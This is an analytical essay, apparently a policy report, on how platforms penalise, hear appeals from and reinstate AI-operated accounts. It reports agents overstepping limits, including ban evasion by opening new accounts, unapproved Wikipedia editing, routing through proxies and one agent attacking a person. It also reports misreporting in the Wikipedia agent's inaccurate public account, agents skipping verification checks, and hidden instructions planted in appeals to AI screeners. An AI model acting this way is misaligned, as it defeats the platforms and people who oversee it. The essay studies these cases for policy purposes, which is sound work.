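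An agent might even evade a ban without being told to. Arbel and colleagues point out that when one approach fails, agents try another. An agent with a browser, an email address and orders to gain followers could respond to a suspension by opening a new account. The operator would then be guilty of ban evasion without having chosen it, so a platform should expect operators to forbid their agents from opening accounts.

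### Linked accounts and verified operators

If someone uses, creates or acquires another channel to get around a restriction, YouTube may terminate all their existing and new channels, along with any channel that features them repeatedly or prominently. X may also suspend associated accounts. Penalising linked accounts makes misusing a disposable account riskier, because the operator could lose more valuable accounts too.

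To find the links, a platform has to compare data such as devices, payment details and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). This reduces everyone's privacy, including that of people who have never broken a rule, and it leads to mistakes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that IP addresses can change and that several users can share one. A platform might mistake two strangers who rent servers from the same company for one operator, and it can fail to link nine accounts run by one careful operator.

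Verifying the operator's identity is more reliable. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe "identity binding", which means checking who a person is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The public doesn't need to see the person's name, just as a number plate doesn't show the name of the car's owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, such as for a lawsuit. Shambaugh would then have had a way to find the person behind the agent that attacked him.

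The privacy risk is much greater, however, because a leak could expose the operator's legal name. Some people, such as whistleblowers or the developer whose bot tracked changes to New York Times headlines, have good reasons to run a bot anonymously. Identity checks also fail when an operator pays someone else to register. The platform would then penalise the registered person, who would at least have something to lose, instead of the operator.

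### IDs for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving the AI its own ID, which would contain a unique identifier and information such as a description of the system, its past incidents and the IDs of any AIs that created it or that it created. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several helpers, possibly at different AI companies. Each helper's ID links back to the original agent, so investigators can trace all the calls to one user. A platform could use the same links to recognise an AI that had copied itself to avoid a ban.

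But each ID would belong to an "instance", roughly one chat session, which is too small a unit for counting strikes. An AI streamer that started a new session every evening would also start with a clean record, unless each new ID pointed back to the previous one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest keeping the same ID when a user reloads a saved session, but they acknowledge that a user could get around this by copying the old text into a new session.

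The company that runs the AI would normally issue the ID, so an AI running on someone's home computer might not have one. Operators could lend their IDs to others, and an innocent operator could get strikes for what someone else did with a stolen ID. A long-lasting ID can also threaten privacy even if it doesn't contain a name, because the record of what an agent did and when may be enough to identify its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments for now, and say that services should still admit AIs without IDs.

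It is also hard to define when an agent is still the same agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests defining a unique agent by its model, operator and declared capabilities. Under a strict version of that definition, an operator could wipe an AI's record by switching to another model. The paper also describes an experiment in which AI agents were supposed to verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the check. Platforms should leave such checks to ordinary software.

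*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also describes a separate channel for agents' traffic, which a platform could shut down in an emergency without affecting people. X's API already works somewhat like this. The channel would work only if agents used it, though, and those that can operate an ordinary website have little reason to unless the platform offers something in return, such as higher posting limits.

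### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a way to enforce bans without learning anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that an applicant is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it. The person keeps the credential on a device. When they sign up for Twitch, the device sends a cryptographic proof that the credential is valid, along with a pseudonym that works only on Twitch. If Twitch bans them and they try to sign up again, it can tell that they are using the same credential. YouTube would receive a different pseudonym, so the two companies couldn't connect the accounts even if they worked together.

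An operator could use the credential to vouch for an AI without pretending to be the one speaking. If the AI misbehaved, the platform could temporarily stop the operator from vouching for any AI. This deals with copies better than an agent ID does, because it limits accounts per person, however many copies of the AI exist. A platform could allow several accounts per credential so that one operator could run more than one AI account.

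Because the credential reveals very little, a victim still can't find out whom to sue, and an operator banned from Twitch can start afresh on YouTube. People without a credential could also lose access to services that require one, and anyone a platform bans by mistake could no longer simply open another account.

The most likely way to cheat is to use other people's credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if platforms let one credential verify unlimited accounts. People would verify accounts and hand them over to AIs, much as bot operators now pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. With a limit of three accounts per credential, an operator who wanted 300 accounts would need at least 100 willing people, each of whom would risk their own access. That would seriously hinder a spam network, but an operator with one banned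 AI streamer would need only one willing friend.

### What is in use in 2026

Companies have built agent identity systems mainly for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that records what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. These systems can help a shop decide whether to accept an order, but they weren't designed to help Twitch determine whether a new AI host belongs to someone it banned last month. Services also lack a common standard for relying on each other's checks. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes digital identity as a patchwork of incompatible systems.

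X asks automated accounts to name an operator and runs liveness checks on suspicious accounts, but neither measure shows whether X has banned the operator before. YouTube's strike rules and Twitch's guidelines don't require an agent ID or a personhood credential. Both companies prohibit evasion and penalise the people they catch.

Platforms could adopt some of the proposals without waiting for a standard. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes owning an agent, which makes a person responsible for it, from delegating to it, which lets it act for a limited time. In its example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. A streaming platform could similarly require operators to renew an AI's permission to broadcast every 30 days. This wouldn't stop a determined evader, but an AI whose operator had lost interest would stop broadcasting within a month.

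## Appeals: who may contest a decision and with what evidence

A platform can wrongly penalise an AI-operated account just as it can a person's, and an appeal gives someone a chance to correct the mistake. Appeals also make the platform explain its decision, and they make it harder for the platform to remove an account arbitrarily.

The reasons for allowing appeals still apply when an AI runs the account. After a mistaken ban, the operator loses the account and fans lose the show, even if no person chose the words. An explanation may be more useful to an AI's operator than to a human streamer, since the operator may have been asleep when the AI made the remark. The operator also holds the contract with the platform, so it has the most to fear from arbitrary treatment.

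Contrition doesn't carry over, because a language model can write the remorseful appeal that Twitch recommends while the account's filter is still switched off.

### Grounds for an appeal

An account holder can appeal on three grounds, each of which needs different evidence: that the platform mistook a person for a machine, that the account's words broke no rule, or that the penalty is too heavy for the violation.

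Someone whom a platform has mistaken for a bot needs to show that a person made the posts. Passing one of X's liveness checks doesn't show that, so drafts, raw recordings and project files are better evidence, particularly for YouTube creators who never appear on camera. The operator of an AI account can't honestly claim that a person made the posts, but can argue that the platform mistook a permitted bot for spam. The woman in Cork could point to her weather poet's label, her name in its bio and any written approval from X.

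Whether a post broke a rule usually depends on what it says. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body for users in the EU, describes two disputes over TikTok suspensions that it decided by looking at what the posts said. A Dutch user had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the reviewers agreed with TikTok that the post promoted or incited violence. In a Romanian case, they found that a post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed their recommendation to restore it and remove the strike. The reviewers could have reached the same decisions if a language model had written both posts.

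An appeal against the severity of a penalty depends much more on the operator's conduct. The operator admits that the AI broke a rule but argues, for example, that a viewer tricked it or that someone muted the stream within seconds. Operators have to choose their argument early, because a language model's logs won't help an operator who has already claimed that a person wrote every word.

### The steps in the EU's Digital Services Act

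The Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decisions.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account for breaking its rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, identify the rule, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to contest the decision. Vedal would have learned much more from such a statement than he did in January 2023.

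Platforms don't have to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and the Act's introduction mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading it. A labelled account that posts one poem a day is not deceptive, high-volume or commercial. But the platform decides whether the exception applies before the user can respond, so a creator mistaken for a spammer may get no explanation.

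Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the content broke no rule, or if the complaint indicates that "the complainant's conduct does not warrant the measure taken". That phrase helps operators of AI accounts because it lets them submit evidence about what they did as well as what the AI said. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. Small companies are generally exempt from this article and the ones that follow.

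Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and users pay little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The decision isn't binding. Both sides only have to engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court. Users also need to find a body that covers their platform. In March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe covered YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and three of Meta's services, but not X or Twitch.

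Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson could recognise as illegal without analysing it. The platform must warn the user first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable time. In deciding, the platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their seriousness and, if identifiable, the user's intention.

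An AI streamer's illegal statements can be high in number but a small share of what it says. Suppose an AI that streams continuously speaks a sentence every ten seconds, and four of its sentences in 90 days are manifestly illegal. Four is a lot for one account, but it is only about one sentence in 194,000. The Act leaves the platform to weigh the number against the share.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act rarely decides what happens to an account, because most enforcement concerns content that breaks a platform's own rules. Such content accounted for 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

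### Whose rights an AI account exercises

The Act gives these rights to a "recipient of the service", defined as "any natural or legal person" who uses it. A language model is neither a human being nor an organisation with legal personhood, so it has no right to an explanation or an appeal. An appeal on behalf of an AI streamer relies on the rights of the person or company that runs the channel.

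The Act also lets users authorise a legal person or a public body to exercise their rights for them, and an AI is neither. But an operator can still use an AI to write the complaint, as they might use a translator. The position could change if lawmakers created A-corps, the AI-run entities that Arbel and colleagues propose. An A-corp would be a legal person, so its AIs could presumably complain on its behalf without any human deciding to.

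The Act justifies explanations partly by users' freedom of expression, which is hard to apply to an account whose words nobody chose. Still, the operator chose the character, and the audience has an interest in hearing it. The Act also mentions freedom of information, but a fan who has only lost access to a show doesn't appear to have a right to appeal.

Viewers who report an AI have the right to appeal. If a platform leaves up a remark that doubts the Holocaust, the person who reported it can complain to the platform and then go to an outside body. In the year to March 2026, 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe came from people or organisations that wanted content removed. When its reviewers examined the content in these disputes, they sided with the complainant 63% of the time.

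### How often appeals succeed

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this rate can't be applied to all decisions. It also combines decisions about single posts with account closures, and doesn't separate AI-operated accounts from others.

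Outside bodies disagree with platforms more often, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions where reviewers saw the content. Its rate for account suspensions was only 35%, based on fewer than 150 cases.

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions, and about 88% favoured the user, but most of those were defaults. In 72% of all cases, the Centre found for the user because the platform had not supplied the content. Reviewers examined the content and disagreed with the platform in only 17%. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) gave an earlier overturn rate of more than three-quarters, which probably also includes defaults.

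Missing evidence is worst in suspension disputes. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but some platforms say they can't find it, and others send different material, such as the user's profile text. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. If platforms mainly send evidence when they are confident of winning, the true share of disputed suspensions that are wrong is higher than 35%.

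YouTube has published less about its appeals. It terminated 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*, but gave no figure for how many it restored. YouTube has written only that the majority of terminations are upheld on appeal, though Search Engine Journal quotes it as saying the "vast majority" and admitting that "a handful" were mistakes. If one termination in a thousand was wrong, 12,000 channels were wrongly terminated that year, and a handful of reversals would mean that appeals missed nearly all of them.

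Public complaints can't show the error rate either, though there have been many. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reports that creators were describing wrongful automated terminations daily in December 2025, while the CEO, Neal Mohan, said YouTube's AI moderation was improving "literally every week".

Even when a creator wins an appeal, the platform may not act on the ruling. Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle* describes the case of Oleksandr, who ran the channel Chase Car. In 2024, YouTube stopped paying him on the grounds that he reused other people's material, then restored the payments after a human reviewer found that his videos were original. That November, it terminated the channel for spam, although he says his videos had not changed. He also says YouTube rejected his appeal instantly. If no person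 reviewed the appeal, the rejection would be hard to reconcile with Article 20. In July 2025, the dispute body ADROIT ruled in his favour because YouTube could not identify a violation, but YouTube did not act on the ruling.

### What an AI's operator can show

If the software kept logs, an AI's operator may have something close to a record of how a remark was formed, whereas a human streamer can explain what they meant but can't produce such a record.

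| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt and its past versions | Whether the operator asked for an offensive character | Whether other instructions existed |
| Messages sent to the model | Whether a viewer provoked the remark | Whether the operator planted that viewer |
| Filter record | Whether the filter checked the sentence | Whether the filter was any good |
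| Model version | Whether the model had recently changed | Whether the operator tested the new one |
| Time of any mute or shutdown | How quickly someone stepped in | Whether anyone was watching before that |

Moderation logs could have resolved the dispute over *Nothing, Forever*, whose makers gave two explanations for Larry's routine. A log would contain a passing result if the moderation tool had checked the routine and missed the problem, but no entry if the software had never sent the routine to the tool.

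An operator can also test the same model by giving it the same input a thousand times. If the model denies a massacre in 400 of those runs, the operator deployed an AI that would predictably fail a direct question. If it does so only once, bad luck is a more believable explanation. But the test requires the same model, settings and preceding conversation, and the provider may have retired that model before anyone reads the appeal.

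These records mainly help an operator appeal the severity of a penalty. They rarely help an operator who argues that the words were harmless, because the recording already contains the words. They also help only if the platform accepts them. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes that shortfalls can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

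### Selective evidence and viewers' privacy

Operators keep their own logs, so they can edit them or submit only the parts that help their case. As a partial remedy, operators could send the platform a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. The platform could then check whether anyone had altered the log since that day, but not whether the software had recorded everything. The model provider's records could confirm which model was running, unless the operators ran it on their own hardware.

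Accurate logs can also hurt an operator's appeal. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun would have gained nothing by submitting the messages telling it to handle complaints itself. If a platform accepts excuses without logs, careless operators will be better off keeping none. A platform should therefore not shorten a penalty based on a claim that ordinary logs could have confirmed, such as that the filter was running, without logs to support it.

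Logs also contain what other people wrote. A fan may have told an AI streamer about an illness, and an AI with a long-term memory may bring it up weeks later. Twitch already has the messages from its own chat, so an operator could refer to them by time instead of sending copies, but Twitch may not have messages that came from another platform through a combined chat. Operators can remove names and send only the minutes around the disputed remark, but the reviewer should choose which minutes, because an operator could trim the log to hide an embarrassing exchange.

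### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

An AI agent publicly argued its own side after Wikipedia's volunteer editors blocked it in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, named after the agent's Wikipedia account, covers the case most fully. The agent began editing in the first week of March and created several articles, including one on Long Bets. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then admitted that it was built with Claude and ran on OpenClaw. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account for running a bot without Wikipedia's approval.

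Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page, which blocked users can usually still edit, what the account was for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator, though no one had asked for the name. When an editor posted the string again, it had no effect. The agent responded by complaining about that editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

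In *The Interrogation*, a blog post dated 12 March, the agent TomWikiAssist (2026) didn't contest its block, calling it "fair" because it had edited at scale without approval. It objected mainly to how editors had treated it afterwards, and pointed out that block appeals assume "someone who can be reasoned with". It also wrote that its operator, Bryan, had set a general direction but had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

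Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, and reports that he called the ban an "overreaction". A reviewer who treated the blog post as an appeal could have closed the case at once, but Jacobs's objection would have raised the question of whether the penalty was too heavy. If the operator holds the right to appeal, as under the EU's rules, his objection is the one the reviewer should consider.

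The agent's account of events was also unreliable. In its post, it left out the conduct complaint and said that the string of characters didn't affect its responses, although the first attempt apparently had silenced it. An editor found evidence in the operator's public code history that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo also quotes the agent as writing that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it. That can't be right if the account began in the first week of March, a date also given in IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

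It is unclear how much of the public argument was the agent's own idea. Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. In *Tom's Blog*, tom-assistant describes a rule that Jacobs reviews each post before publication, after a wait of one or two days. The rule is meant to prevent hasty posts after a conflict and refers to the crabby-rathbun incident, in which an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. If Jacobs was already following this rule on 12 March, he had approved the agent's public defence, although nobody had approved its edits.

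### Appeals written by agents

The Wikipedian judged that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. An agent can reply to every question at any hour, and each reply takes up a reviewer's time. If agents had appealed all 12 million of YouTube's terminations in 2025, and a reviewer had spent five minutes on each, the work would have taken a million hours, or about 550 people working full-time for a year.

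Platforms shouldn't reject appeals just because an AI wrote them. Reviewers can't reliably recognise AI writing, and their mistakes would hurt people the platform had already mistaken for bots. An AI can also help operators who struggle to write in the platform's language, and using software to draft an argument doesn't make it less sound.

Limiting the number of appeals is sensible. YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. Creators have a year to submit it, according to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, so they have time to gather evidence. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms should count those complaints by operator, since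 someone with fifty accounts could otherwise submit fifty times as many.

If a platform uses AI to sort appeals, an appeal or an attached chat log could also contain hidden instructions for the software to approve it. Wikipedia's editors used a similar trick to silence the agent. Human supervision, which Article 20 already requires, should catch some of these attempts.

A platform should also ask the operator to sign the appeal, confirming that they want to appeal and that the facts are correct. The Wikipedia agent volunteered its operator's name, and another agent might admit to a violation that never happened. Signing also ensures that the operator knows about the penalty, which an agent with access to the inbox might otherwise handle alone. If nobody will sign, the platform needn't open a formal appeal, but it should still correct an obvious mistake the agent points out, such as suspending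 the wrong account.

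## Reinstatement: showing that the fault is fixed

Suspensions usually end on a set date, whether or not anyone has changed anything. That makes some sense for a person, who has time to calm down, think about the rule and feel the loss of income. An AI streamer does none of this while suspended, and it returns with whatever prompt, filter and model its operator left in place.

A platform could let an account return once its operator shows that the cause of the violation is gone, instead of suspending it for a fixed period. If the filter on an AI's voice is disconnected and the operator reconnects it in an hour, a 14-day suspension keeps a working channel off the air for another 335 hours. If the operator doesn't reconnect it, the fault will still be there when the suspension ends, whether that is after 14 days or a year.

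Letting an account return as soon as it is repaired barely deters carelessness. An operator who could return an hour after a violation would lose only an hour's income. In the earlier example of a channel earning $500 a day, the filter paid for itself only if a suspension lasted more than four days, so this operator would skip the filter and wait for something to go wrong. A platform that wants both deterrence and repair could keep the account suspended until at least, say, five days have passed and the operator has shown evidence of a repair. The makers of *Nothing, Forever* seem to have done something similar by choice, since their show stayed away a little longer than its suspension while they worked on a moderation tool.

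### How Wikipedia lets bots back

Wikipedia already treats people and bots differently in this respect. Under its blocking policy as of spring 2024, volunteer administrators block accounts from editing to prevent damage and "not to punish users", and the length of a block should depend on how likely the user is to repeat the behaviour. Administrators may not block angry people just so that they "cool down", because this often makes things worse. The policy therefore gives little support to waiting as a remedy, even for humans.

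The policy sets no waiting period for bots. Administrators should unblock faulty or unapproved bots once they "gain approval or are repaired", so a block may last a few hours or indefinitely. But if administrators block a bot's operator for the operator's own conduct, they may block the bot for the same length of time.

This works because Wikipedia's editors know a lot about a bot before it starts. Wikipedia's bot policy, also in its spring 2024 version, requires operators to state precisely what a bot will do and to get approval for each task. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience, typically authorises a short trial during which people monitor the bot. The operator must review the trial edits and correct any mistakes. The bot's page must prominently identify the operator's account, and the operator is responsible for repairing any damage.

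Many bots also have a stop button that other editors can press. Editors should try that first, then talk to the operator, and they can ask for a block if neither works or the matter is urgent. If only one of a bot's tasks is going wrong, administrators should preferably disable just that task. When they block a bot, they turn off a setting that would also block other accounts at the same internet address, so the operator can keep editing and any other bots there can keep working.

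The agent TomWikiAssist, which Wikipedia blocked in March 2026, had skipped almost all of this. It had no approval, and it answered questions about itself, although the policy tells operators not to use a bot's account for that. The string of characters that first silenced it worked as an improvised stop button, which the operator apparently disabled. In principle, the agent could return if it gained approval, but that became less likely the same month, when editors adopted a stricter guideline on AI. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, editors may use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing, but only with human review and only if the model adds no content of its own. An agent that writes articles on its own would not meet that standard.

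A developer at Fedora, a volunteer project that makes a version of the Linux operating system, raised the same idea in a 2021 mailing-list discussion. He argued that one bot's history of misbehaviour did not justify banning all bots, and suggested a policy under which bots that broke the rules or tended to break things would be "disabled until fixed".

### Why a large platform would find this harder

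Platforms terminate many accounts but would have to check repairs for only some of them, because most spammers would never apply for reinstatement. YouTube terminated 12 million channels in 2025. If checking a repair took an hour, checking one for every channel would take about 6,600 reviewers working full-time for a year. If one owner in a hundred applied, 66 reviewers would be enough, and Google could easily afford them. Reviewers could also spend less time on small accounts. In Route Fifty's *Building the bots that keep Wikipedia fresh* (2020), researcher Jeffrey Nickerson explains that Wikipedia may vet a bot less if it will do something minor on a few pages than if it will create many new ones.

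A bigger obstacle is that a platform often can't define what it means for an AI streamer to work properly. Anyone can check whether a Wikipedia bot with the narrow job of removing deleted categories from articles is doing it correctly, but an AI streamer's job is to talk about anything with anyone. Wikipedia generally doesn't let unsupervised bots make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because nobody can anticipate every mistake. Almost everything an AI streamer says depends on context, so most AI streamers wouldn't be approved in the first place under Wikipedia's standards.

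Mistakes on Wikipedia are also easier to undo than an insult viewers have already heard, because every edit stays in a public history and another editor can reverse it. Wikipedia can therefore try out a bot on real articles with less risk, and its volunteers can inspect the results without asking the operator for private logs.

Even so, the system helps only with operators who take part in it, because nobody can negotiate a repair with an operator who never comes forward. Less than two weeks after the TomWikiAssist affair began, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The Wikipedian reports that it ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. It went quiet, and an administrator blocked it. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes a larger case in which agents run by OpenAI attempted edits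 without the disclosure and approval that Wikipedia still requires. The foundation that hosts the site complained that its staff increasingly had to "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents".

### What a clean test shows

An operator who does come forward will probably say that the AI has passed a test. The simplest test is to generate a large number of outputs and count the violations. If the true violation rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* outputs is:

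(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean outputs, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 outputs with no violations.

Wikipedia's trials are far smaller. In a 2008 discussion on the talk page of Wikipedia's bot policy (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), an editor thought they typically covered 50 or 100 edits. By the same formula, 50 edits without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 6%, and 100 show only that it is probably below 3%. At Wikipedia's usual speed limit of 20 edits a minute, a 3% error rate would mean 36 bad edits an hour. Wikipedia can tolerate that uncertainty because people can notice and reverse bad edits, though not always quickly. The editor who started the discussion had woken up to find that a malfunctioning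 bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours.

For an AI streamer, even 30,000 clean outputs are weak evidence that the fault is fixed. They support only a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower. An AI that speaks a sentence every ten seconds produces 8,640 sentences a day, so at that rate it would still commit almost one violation a day. It would take 540,000 clean sentences to support the rate used in the earlier strike calculations, one violation per 500 hours.

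Someone also has to check the outputs, and reading 30,000 of them at five seconds each takes about 42 hours. Software is faster but misses some violations. If it catches only half, a clean result supports a limit of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the operator needs twice as many outputs to support the same limit. Operators can also repeat the test until they pass by chance. An AI with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-output test once, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A platform should therefore ask for the results of every run.

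The most serious problem is that live viewers' messages differ from those in a test set. An AI might break a rule in 1 in 100,000 replies to ordinary messages but in 1 in 100 replies to people trying to provoke it. If the test contains only ordinary messages, the AI has a 74% chance of producing 30,000 replies without a violation. On a live stream where 1 in 20 messages is meant to provoke it, the AI would break a rule in about 1 in 2,000 replies, or more than four times a day at the same pace.

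Adding hostile messages to the test helps, but they don't adapt as viewers do. Once someone finds a prompt that makes the AI break a rule, others can copy it within minutes, so violations on a stream aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are. An AI that remembers earlier conversation may also fail in the fifth hour of a stream in a way that no test of single replies would reveal.

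Even a good test covers only the system the operator tested. If the model provider updates the model the following week, the 30,000 outputs will have come from a system that no longer runs the account.

Testing can still show whether a repair worked for a particular prompt. If the AI used to deny a massacre in 400 out of 1,000 replies to a prompt and now does so in none, the repair has almost certainly worked for that prompt. A platform could reasonably require this test after every serious violation, using both the original prompt and reworded versions, and treat any general claim of safety with much more caution.

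### Conditions for coming back

Because tests leave so much uncertain, a platform could let an account return under conditions that limit the damage if the repair fails. On Wikipedia, for example, administrators can attach conditions when they unblock a user, if the user agrees, and a review of an approved bot can result in extra conditions on how it operates.

Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records the text-chat network's policy of treating a language model as "capable of spuriously taking any action its harness allows", where the harness is the software that connects the model to the outside world. This useful starting assumption implies that restricting what an AI can do is safer than relying on its good behaviour in a test. An agent without permission to open new accounts can't evade a ban by itself, however it responds to a suspension. But an AI streamer needs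 permission to speak, so the platform has to limit when and how it speaks.

Five conditions seem worth considering.

| Condition | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Says what went wrong and what the operator changed | The operator may be mistaken or lying |
| Delay before broadcast | Lets a filter or person stop a sentence before viewers hear it | Makes conversation slower |
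| Human on call | Someone can shut the AI down | Arrives after the first violation |
| Limited hours | Fewer chances for a violation | Costs a nonstop channel most of its airtime |
| Notice of model changes | Prompts a new test | The operator may not know about a change |

Some of these measures work much better together. A ten-second delay helps only if a person or software checks the output before it goes out, and a person watching without a delay can step in only after the offending sentence has gone out. If the person is on call and takes five minutes to respond, another 30 sentences will go out first. The incident report should name a specific cause, which would have forced the makers of *Nothing, Forever* to work out which of their two explanations was right.

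For a hobbyist who streams a few evenings a week, meeting these conditions requires mostly time. She can write the report in an hour or two and stay at her computer while the AI is talking, ready to mute it. The large test would require her to read 30,000 sentences. If her channel earns $2 a day, returning nine days early is worth $18, so it would be sensible for her to wait out the suspension instead.

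For a company, nearly the reverse is true. If its channel earns $500 a day, returning after five days instead of 14 is worth $4,500, far more than the roughly $830 it would cost to pay people $20 an hour to read the test outputs. But paying someone the same wage to watch a nonstop stream would cost $480 a day, leaving only $20. The company would do better to stream for limited hours. If its best eight hours bring in 60% of its income, it would earn $300 a day, pay the monitor $160 and keep $140. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a platform should let operators choose between strong evidence and close supervision instead of demanding both from everyone.

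The benefit to viewers depends on how many there are. It makes little sense to require a paid monitor for an AI that talks to 20 people, unless what it said was dangerous. Conditions should also expire if nothing goes wrong. On Wikipedia, conditions attached to lifting a block of a year or less can last at most a year.

### When a changed account is still the same account

Operators often repair an AI by replacing part of it. The staff of *Nothing, Forever*, for example, promised to stop using the model that had written the offensive routine. If a platform treated any account with a new model as a new account, operators could escape their records by changing models. But a platform that ignored the change entirely would keep a channel off the air because of a model the channel no longer used.

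Both problems become easier to solve if the platform separates the record of violations from the evidence of repair. The record shows how carefully the operator has run the account, and it stays relevant after a change of model because the same operator usually chose both models. The evidence of repair applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and filter, and it expires when the operator substantially changes any of them.

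| What changes | Does the old violation still count? | Is the old test still good evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name and avatar | Yes | Mostly |
| Persona prompt | Yes | No |
| Model | Yes | No |
| Operator, with the same setup | Yes | Yes |
| Operator and setup | Probably not | No |

Wikipedia similarly lets an operator fix a bug or make a small improvement without asking anyone, but a completely new task usually needs new approval. The policy is stricter for bots with administrator powers, whose operators must monitor them closely during development and trials, "including after code updates". A platform could likewise ignore minor edits to a prompt but ask for a new test when an operator changes the model or turns a cheerful character into an insulting one.

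The last row of the table is the easiest to abuse. Someone who buys a suspended channel and replaces everything has done nothing wrong, but an operator could pretend to sell the channel to a friend, so the platform would have to verify the new operator before clearing the record. An agent ID would help only if it showed changes of model and operator as well as the account's history.

Libera.Chat's staff may also ban a piece of software that is prone to breaking the rules through misconfiguration. An operator then can't get back on by opening a new account, but might by switching to better software. Such a ban makes sense when the software itself is at fault, but it also affects careful people who use the same program. Several people running agents had written to Libera.Chat, apparently believing that its policy didn't apply to their software, which suggests that operators can be poor judges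 of whether their setup is the problem.

### YouTube's second chances

YouTube mainly requires terminated creators to wait before they can return. It used to treat terminations as lifelong unless an appeal succeeded. Tubefilter's *YouTube will reinstate some banned channels* (2025) reports that YouTube launched a "second chance" programme for some terminated creators on 9 October 2025. They can apply a year after termination. YouTube doesn't return the old channel or its subscribers, but successful applicants can open a new channel, upload any old videos that comply with the rules and apply to earn money again once the channel qualifies.

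Creators can't use the programme if YouTube terminated them for copyright infringement or for violating its Creator Responsibility policies, or if they deleted their channel or Google account. For other applicants, YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the creator's activity, on or off the platform, has harmed its community or may continue to. MediaPost's *YouTube Explains Why Only Some Banned Creators Will Be Welcomed Back* adds that applicants must accept a formal review of their activity on and off the platform. A creator who gets a new channel and loses it as well currently has no other way to return, according to PPC Land's *YouTube launches pilot program for terminated creators*.

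YouTube's help page doesn't mention automated channels. Spam isn't on its list of excluded violations, so the owner of an AI channel terminated for mass production can apparently apply if the option appears in their account. The owners of the two fake-trailer channels terminated in December 2025 reach the one-year mark in December 2026. Their chances may still be poor, because a channel that uploaded hundreds of near-identical videos looks like a persistent violator.

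On the page, YouTube doesn't ask applicants to show that they have fixed anything. For an automated channel, it could ask which software made the old videos, what the operator has changed and who will check the new ones. Otherwise, an operator could wait a year, get a new channel and connect it to the same software.

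## When the platform runs the AI account itself: Grok on X

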